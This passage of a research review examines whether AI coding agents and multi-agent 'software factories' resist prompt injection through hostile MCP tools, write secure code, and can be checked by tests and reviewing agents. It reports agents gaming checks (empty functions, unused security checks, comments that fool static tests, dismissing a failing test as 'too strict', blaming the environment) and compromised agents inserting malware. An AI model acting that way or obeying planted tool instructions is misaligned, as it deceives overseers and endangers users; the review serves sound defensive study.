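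Security companies have also reported high success rates for attacks. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet Security succeeded in 85 percent of its attempts against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its June result came before auto mode was the default, so the result is more a reason to test further than a measure of the risk today.

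### Seven products with the same hostile tools

The product around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) connected seven products to a hostile MCP server whose tools came with planted instructions, and tried four attacks on each. They used versions from November 2025. In the table, "partly" means an attack met some restriction or warning, or worked only under certain conditions.

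| Product | Read private files | Record the user's activity | Show a deceptive link | Run outside code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partly | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partly | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Blocked |
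| Gemini CLI | Partly | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partly | Partly | Blocked | Partly |

The products fully blocked 16 of the 28 attacks, and only 5 succeeded outright. Huang and colleagues rank Claude Desktop and Cline as the safest, partly because both gave users clear warnings. This ranking is generous to Cline, since running an attacker's code is probably the most dangerous of the four outcomes.

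Much of the protection came from the model refusing to cooperate. None of the products thoroughly checked a tool's description before accepting the tool, and five didn't check it at all. A company that switched to a cheaper or more compliant model could therefore lose much of its protection without changing any security settings. Some attacks also failed for reasons unrelated to good judgement. For example, Claude Code and Gemini CLI avoided the deceptive link because they run in a text-only terminal.

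In the same study, only Cline clearly showed users everything the agent was about to send to a tool. The other six hid some of it or required scrolling, so even a careful user could have approved an attack without seeing the malicious part.

These results are a year old, and the tests predate Anthropic's auto mode. Huang and colleagues report a single verdict for each attack and don't say how often it would succeed over many attempts. Their findings are more useful for showing where protection came from than for choosing a product today.

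### A test that would settle more

A better comparison would test people and classifiers on the same realistic work, and would be run by researchers whom no vendor pays. Developers would work on their own projects for several weeks, after agreeing to be deceived occasionally. As in Anthropic's study, the researchers could change only the text of a prompt, so that a wrong answer did no damage. Some developers would review every action themselves, some would use a classifier, and some would review only the actions that a classifier flagged as uncertain. The last group matters because many products work roughly that way, and people who see five prompts a week may do much better than people who see fifty a day.

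The test would need harmless requests that look almost the same as the dangerous ones, because otherwise it could reward a classifier that flags everything. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program, which might be safe in one project and destructive in another. It found that models judging only the text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Predicting a command's effects reduced the harm but not the false alarms, while observing its actual effects reduced both.

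A study of whether people catch dangerous commands should also vary how the requests are displayed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about safe and unsafe requests, using four displays. Two displays contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other organised them around their combined consequences. A similar comparison on developers' own projects could show whether people miss dangerous commands because they are tired or because the prompts are hard to understand, because better displays would help with confusing prompts but might do little about tiredness.

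For planted instructions, the researchers would hire skilled attackers and give them the finished product, a fixed budget and several weeks to improve their methods. The attackers would start again after every major update. The researchers would report how much work the first success took and how reliably the best attack then worked, instead of an average success rate over a fixed list of attacks. They would repeat the same attacks with the classifier switched off, to separate its effect from the model's, and again inside a sandbox with strict egress control.

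If skilled attackers still failed after weeks of work, companies could reasonably let agents read strangers' text with only a classifier checking the agents' actions. If the attackers usually found a reliable method within days, a classifier would still be useful for catching everyday mistakes, but companies would have to keep secrets and unrestricted network access away from any agent that reads such text.

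## Do tests and reviewing agents catch flawed or malicious code?

A busy platform relies mainly on tests and reviewing agents to keep bad code from users. They must guard against honest mistakes, agents that pass a check without fulfilling its purpose, and people who want the software to do harm.

### Working code with security flaws

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, but a security flaw usually lets it do something extra that only an attacker would try. For example, the web shop's password-reset page could send every link to the right customer and still let a stranger find out which email addresses have accounts.

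*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leave such flaws in code that otherwise works. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and gave agents a description of what the missing code should do. The descriptions never mentioned security. Each vulnerability became three tasks of different sizes, from a few functions to a large part of the project. One set of hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, and another tried to attack the running program.

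Depending on the model, between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of solutions worked. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code was both working and secure in only 25.1 percent of tasks. For the other five models, that figure ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent. About 89 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions worked, and nearly three-quarters of those contained a vulnerability.

Code can pass extensive functional tests and still be insecure. In one attempt, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports uploaded files. It wrote its own test program, found and fixed a bug in its handling of corrupt files, and ended up with 33 checks. The testing was thorough but covered only the behaviour in the description. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it trusted the contents of the uploaded files too much.

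Every task comes from a place where a developer had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to fix, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. We also can't tell whether agents do worse than people, because the original code was vulnerable every time. The benchmark does show that passing functional tests is very weak evidence of security.

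The type of flaw made a large difference. The table gives results for all six models together.

| Kind of flaw | What the code has to prevent | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Use of the wrong part of the computer's memory | 34.3% |
| File handling | Access to files outside the intended folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Input that runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Actions the user has no right to take | 18.3% |
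| Unwanted server requests | Contact with addresses the server should refuse | 2.4% |
| Exposed information | Disclosure of data the user shouldn't have | 0.7% |

Careful programmers prevent memory errors with checks right next to the relevant code, and models have learned to do the same. The last two kinds depend on a policy that may not appear anywhere in the code. An agent couldn't learn from the shop's login system that strangers mustn't find out who the customers are.

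*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) summarises two benchmarks from 2025 that also show a wide gap between how often agents' code works and how often it is secure. In SusVibes, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet got 61 percent of tasks working, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were secure. In SecureAgentBench, the best agent wrote correct and secure code for 15.2 percent of tasks, and more than a fifth of the working solutions added vulnerabilities to the original code. The tasks differ too much between benchmarks to show whether agents have improved since.

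Both of the older benchmarks found that reminding agents about security made little difference. Wu and colleagues had more success with a single sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the four models they retested, it raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 46.2 percent. The fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained only 1.1 points.

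A factory can easily add such a reminder to every coding agent's definition. But most solutions were still insecure with it, and it barely helped with exposed information or unwanted server requests. For those problems, someone probably has to write the policy into the requirements so that a test can check it. For example, a requirement could be that the password reset page must give the same response whether or not an account exists.

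### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Code can also work and contain no known vulnerability, yet still be unfit for a project to accept. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether code meets that higher standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task. They listed what they would require before merging a change, including meaningful tests, no unrelated edits and code that follows the project's conventions. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score based on the full list.

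In one task, a program printed warnings from many places, and the agent had to create a single function for warnings and use it everywhere. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and printed the rest directly, as before. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved. The maintainers treated this as a reason not to merge.

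Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October and put more weight on requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For instance, a user may report a bug in one place when it also exists in another. If the shop's website stopped accepting expired reset links but its phone app still took them, a test of the website would pass, but customers would still be at risk.

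The best model scored 45.5 percent when the new version came out. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison.

This score is an average mark, not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. Because no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 49.1 percent must have met every essential requirement. If those solutions earned 80 percent of the available marks on average, about 61 percent of all solutions would have met the essential requirements (0.491 ÷ 0.8). A factory that merged everything would then accept roughly two unsuitable changes in every five on tasks of this difficulty.

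The harder version also widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the previous version and by nearly 28 on this one. A company that chose a cheaper model because it did almost as well on an easier benchmark could be disappointed by how the model handles vague requests.

Human-written code doesn't always meet the standard either. In 80 percent of tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's audits found overlooked cases. In one audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Reviewing agents can evidently find serious flaws that people have missed, but one discovery doesn't show how often they do.

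### Correct code that fails its tests

Tests can also reject working code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real Python projects that AI companies long used to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of about 138 of these problems, or 27.6 percent. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected working code.

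OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rest of the benchmark probably has fewer faulty tests. But even if every other test were perfect, about 82 of the 500 problems, or more than 16 percent, would have a faulty test. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and faulty tests may partly explain that apparent slowdown. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

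Wrong grades often come from reusing tests that developers wrote for their own version of a change. These tests may require a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that an independent judge disputed the grade in 32.4 percent of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which takes its tests from the original projects. The judge disputed 1.4 percent on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote the tests by hand for the benchmark.

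Tests that fail correct code can do more harm in a software factory than in a benchmark, because the factory's agents may change the code to pass them. Suppose a shop decides that password reset links should expire after one hour, but an old test still requires a link to work the next morning. A coding agent trying to pass that test may restore the old behaviour. If engineers learn that failures are often false, they may also start to override test results, including correct ones.

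Lu and colleagues have a language model adjust each test to the names and wording in a solution before the test runs. This should reduce false rejections over harmless differences, but the model could also change a test so that flawed code passes. It seems safer to let the model adjust only names and have people approve any change to what a test requires.

### Agents that satisfy the check and miss its purpose

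StrongDM's agents wrote code that passed tests without doing the job, and some of Sumner's agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. While Wu and colleagues were building their benchmark, their security experts found the same weakness in an existing collection of tests. Many of the tests examined a program's text instead of running it, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding certain comments and leaving the vulnerability in place.

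The experts rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program. They then submitted the vulnerable code with the correct fix pasted in as comments, to confirm that the new tests would reject it.

The experts then read 20 failed attempts by each model. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote a security check that the rest of the program never used. DeepSeek V4 Pro added checks that did nothing useful, and often cited problems with its environment instead of running the project's build scripts. When Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes concluded that "the test is too strict". This may not have been deliberate deception, but a reviewer who looked only for whether a check existed would have approved some of the code. The experts read only failed attempts, so their findings don't show how often these problems occur overall.

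Hiding tests from the agent, as StrongDM does with its scenarios, removes the easiest shortcuts. Wu and colleagues kept the tests out of the agent's container. When the agent stopped, they copied only the files it had permission to change into a separate container and ran the tests there. Any software factory could do the same.

However, hiding a test doesn't help an agent understand what the test is for. None of the agents could see the security tests, and most of their code failed them. The tests also become less secret if the factory keeps sending failures back to the agents.

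How often a factory runs its hidden tests also matters. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) grades agents on a series of requests in the same codebase. Its main score depends only on the final state of the code, so an agent can break something, happen to repair it later and still pass. A stricter score also counts mistakes made along the way. It is more relevant to a company that releases every change, because customers would have used the broken version.

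Agents often write tests as well as code, and a bad test can make bad code look safe. FrontierCode checks for this by running the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. If the shop asks an agent to fix code that accepts expired links, the agent's test should fail on the code from before the fix. A test that passes on both versions hasn't detected the change. The check works well for bug fixes but is much weaker for new features, because almost any test of a reset page, however poorly written, would fail on a codebase without one.

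Lu and colleagues also asked each task's author to act like a lazy or hostile programmer and get a passing score with a bad solution. The author then tried a valid solution that differed from the expected one, and Devin looked for further ways to cheat. A factory could run the same checks on its own tests before using them. For example, one agent might try to build a password-reset page that passes every test but still lets in the wrong person.

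### When the author and reviewer miss the same things

A second agent that reviews the code can catch mistakes that nobody has written a test for. How much it helps depends on which mistakes it misses:

```
share of changes that ship with a flaw =
  share in which the author leaves a flaw
  × share of those flaws that the reviewer misses
```

A reviewing agent's general catch rate can be misleading when a coding agent tends to make mistakes that the reviewer overlooks. Suppose the coding agent leaves a flaw in 20 of every 100 changes, and the reviewer normally misses 30 percent of flaws. If the coding agent's flaws are typical, 6 of them get through. If they are mostly of a kind the reviewer tends to overlook, it might miss 80 percent, and 16 would get through.

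Two copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses because they learned from the same material. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that three Claude models reproduced 14 to 19 percent of the changes it sampled almost word for word. A reviewing agent that has memorized the same vulnerable code may miss the flaw because the code is familiar.

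Models from different companies also succeed and fail on the same tasks more often than chance would predict. Of the 450 tasks in the security benchmark, Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 113 and GPT-5.6 Sol for 111. Both succeeded on 62 tasks, compared with about 28 if their successes were unrelated (450 × 0.251 × 0.247). All six models failed on 252 tasks, or 56 percent, compared with about 24 percent if their failures were independent.

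Some tasks are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even without shared training. Either way, a factory can't assume that a second model's mistakes are independent of the first's. Adding models still helps. At least one of the two leading models succeeded on 162 tasks, and at least one of the six did on 198. Wu and colleagues conclude that a second model reviewing the first would cover more vulnerabilities than either alone.

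These results come from models writing code, but a model reviewing finished code may detect flaws that it wouldn't have avoided when writing it. The one-sentence security reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, so the model was evidently able to prevent many of the vulnerabilities it had left in without the reminder. A reviewer built on the same model and instructed to look only for security flaws could probably use some of that ability. It would be less likely to help with exposed information, where even the reminder had little effect.

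### A hostile customer and a compromised agent

*Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one participant wants the software to do harm. In the first scenario, a customer orders an ordinary program, such as a body-mass calculator, with a hidden harmful function. In the second, the customer is honest, but an attacker has altered the instructions of one or more agents.

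Wang and colleagues tried both on three research systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT have fixed roles that cover design, coding and testing in order, while AgentVerse recruits agents to suit the task and has them discuss the work in rounds. The researchers paired each of 40 ordinary programs with each of 12 harmful functions, making 480 cases. The functions came from five classes of malware: trojans, spyware, adware, ransomware and viruses. An attack counted as successful if the finished program could carry out the harmful function.

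The defence was a passage instructing agents not to write harmful code or access sensitive data without authorisation. Wang and colleagues put it in the agents' own instructions to protect against hostile customers, and in the honest customer's request to protect against compromised agents.

| System | Hostile customer, no defence | With defence | Compromised agents, no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
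| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

(The table treats the reported reductions as percentage points, which is the only reading that fits the paper's figures for refusals. It shows the most effective combination of compromised agents and, for hostile customers, the most effective placement of the defence.)

Wang and colleagues think MetaGPT resisted hostile customers better because only its first agent receives the customer's request, while the other two systems pass it to all their agents. This design may also explain why the defence hardly helped MetaGPT against compromised agents, because a warning in the customer's request wouldn't directly reach a compromised programmer later in the process. AgentVerse's group discussions seem to have made it harder for a compromised agent to control a whole stage.

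The attack's success depended heavily on which stage the attacker controlled. In ChatDev, compromising the testing stage alone had the highest success rate, while compromising only the design stage almost never worked. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the coding stage was the most dangerous one to have compromised. Taking over every agent was never the most effective attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents with conflicting goals hesitate, and that harmful material from earlier stages can trigger a later agent's safety training.

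In ChatDev, testers could be more dangerous than programmers, because the testing stage includes a programmer agent that can still change the code, and few agents examine the program after that. A platform can avoid this weakness by giving its testing and reviewing agents no tools for editing the product. GitHub's sample testing agent has every tool switched on, so it would be a poor example to follow.

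The best place for a defence against hostile customers also varied by platform. In MetaGPT it was the design agents, which handle the request first. In ChatDev it was the coding and testing agents together, and testing was the most effective single stage to defend. AgentVerse did best with the defence in every agent, although defending only its coding and testing agents worked nearly as well. A company with limited time could therefore focus on a few agents, but it would have to test its own platform to find out which ones.

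These numbers warrant some caution. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. A language model judged whether each program was harmful, and it agreed with human evaluators 86 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the defence made agents refuse harmless orders, so a system that refused almost everything would have scored very well.

Wang and colleagues tried 13 models in ChatDev and found that using a stronger model didn't stop hostile customers. Their attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet and 42.3 percent against the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models may have been better at building what the customer ordered. Companies have since added more safeguards to their models, so today's rates could be very different.

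### Checking the customer as well as the code

A test for spyware would pass the fake bank page, since only the customer's plans for it are criminal. A factory needs information about what the page is for and who wants it to stop such an order.

AI companies have begun to make access depend partly on who the customer is. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This lets Anthropic give a security company it has checked help that it restricts for strangers.

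Safeguards based on content alone are bound to refuse some honest work. In the security benchmark, Anthropic's safeguards rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, although the tasks described only ordinary functions. Verification should reduce such refusals for approved organisations, but a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account could misuse the extra access.

A software factory complicates this system because it stands between the AI company and the final customer. If a thousand customers place orders through one factory's account, the AI company may not know which of them wanted the fake bank page, and closing the account would also cut off the other 999. The factory is in a better position to act because it can check the identity of customers who want login or payment pages, record which customer ordered each change, and suspend one customer without affecting the rest.

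The factory should also judge an order before the orchestrator divides it. An agent that receives only "add a form with two fields" cannot detect that the finished page will carry a bank's logo. A hostile customer could also split the job into several small orders that each look innocent. The factory would then have to review the customer's whole history, much as auto mode reviews a subagent's.

### The case against more AI review

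Livshits argues that companies can't make AI-written code secure by adding more AI. In the approach he criticises, one model writes the code, another checks it, and a third attacks it to find what the checker missed. All three are probabilistic, and none can search exhaustively.

Livshits points out that the flaws that matter most are usually on paths a program rarely takes, such as those triggered by an error in an unusual file or by two events at almost the same moment. A large program has too many such paths to test them all. The company's own attacking agent has a limited budget and must avoid damaging live systems, while a real attacker can pick one target and keep going. When the company's agent finds nothing, there may still be a flaw on a path it didn't reach.

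If a program has ten exploitable flaws and a reviewing agent has an 80 percent chance of finding each, it will find all ten only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). An attacker needs just one that it missed. A second, equally good reviewer that makes independent mistakes would raise the figure to about 66 percent (0.96^10), but the overlap between models' mistakes suggests the real improvement would be smaller.

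Livshits also thinks time favours attackers, because next year's models may find flaws that today's miss. Some attackers may also have private models that are better than any the company can buy. Formal proof could give a firmer guarantee, but he expects that the systems that produce it will still need people to settle unclear cases. Developers used to accepting every suggestion would then be the weak point.

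Livshits would rather prevent flaws while the model is writing. Strict rules could force it, for example, to include a check whenever it reads from a list. This is difficult with ordinary models, which write from beginning to end, because a later line may add the protection that an unfinished program lacks. He therefore favours diffusion models, which produce the whole program at once, so the rules can apply to all of it. He also notes that many security fixes change only a line or two.

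The security benchmark suggests that this would solve the easier part of the problem. Such rules suit memory errors, which models already avoid more often than other flaws. A general rule about which facts a reset page may reveal is much harder to write, because the answer depends on the business.

Defenders of AI review can also say that Livshits judges it against perfection. Human reviewers also miss flaws, and a company has to choose among the methods it can afford. Livshits himself describes SCGAgent, which predicts the likely flaws in a piece of code, looks up expert advice on them and revises the code, using tests to check that it still works. On one benchmark, it raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 61 to 76 percent. The benchmark consists of small tasks, with solutions averaging about ten lines, so the gain may not carry over to a whole product.

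The company also has some advantages over an attacker. It has the source code, it can run its checks before anyone else sees the program, and a single fix protects every user. When a better model appears, the company can use it to examine old code too. Progress in AI therefore helps defenders as well as attackers, though this doesn't resolve the concern about private models. On balance, Livshits is right that a clean report from a reviewing agent can't certify a program as secure, but the review still helps because each flaw it removes leaves one fewer for an attacker to find.

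### Studies that would give a clearer answer

Until recently, researchers gave these questions little attention. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 academic and industry sources from 2022 to 2025. Only 11 reported security challenges, while 26 reported problems with correctness and reliability. The most popular benchmark, a set of 164 short Python problems, appeared in 29 sources, while the two security benchmarks appeared in one each. Because researchers rarely looked for security problems, the low number of reports is not evidence that such problems are rare.

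The most useful new study would compare factories with human teams. Both would receive the same ordinary requests, with no mention of security, and use their normal tests and reviewers. Independent experts would then attack whatever either group was ready to release. The human teams are needed to judge whether a factory's flaws are worse than those companies already accept.

To measure how often reviewers miss the same flaws, researchers could give the same flawed code changes to several reviewers: the model that wrote them, the same model told to look only for security problems, a model from another company, and a person. They would include sound changes to count false alarms. Distinguishing a reviewer that misses 10 percent of flaws from one that misses 15 percent would take about 700 flawed changes for each, far more than a company is likely to collect from its own incidents.

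A similar experiment could show how much hidden tests reduce cheating. Agents would do the same tasks with tests they could edit, tests they could only read, hidden tests, and hidden tests whose failures were reported to them. A final set of tests, whose results no agent had seen, would determine which solutions really worked.

Someone should repeat the experiment from *Shadows in the Code* on current commercial products to test how they handle hostile customers. The requests should include pages that have a criminal purpose but no malicious code, along with legitimate requests that look almost the same, such as a real bank's request for a new login page. A platform that refused both would prevent this kind of abuse, but it would also turn away legitimate customers such as banks.

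Finally, researchers need to follow the code after release. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) does part of this by comparing agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects and studying the maintenance they need after merging. Vulnerabilities can take years to be discovered, and the largest factories have been merging code at their current pace for only a few months.
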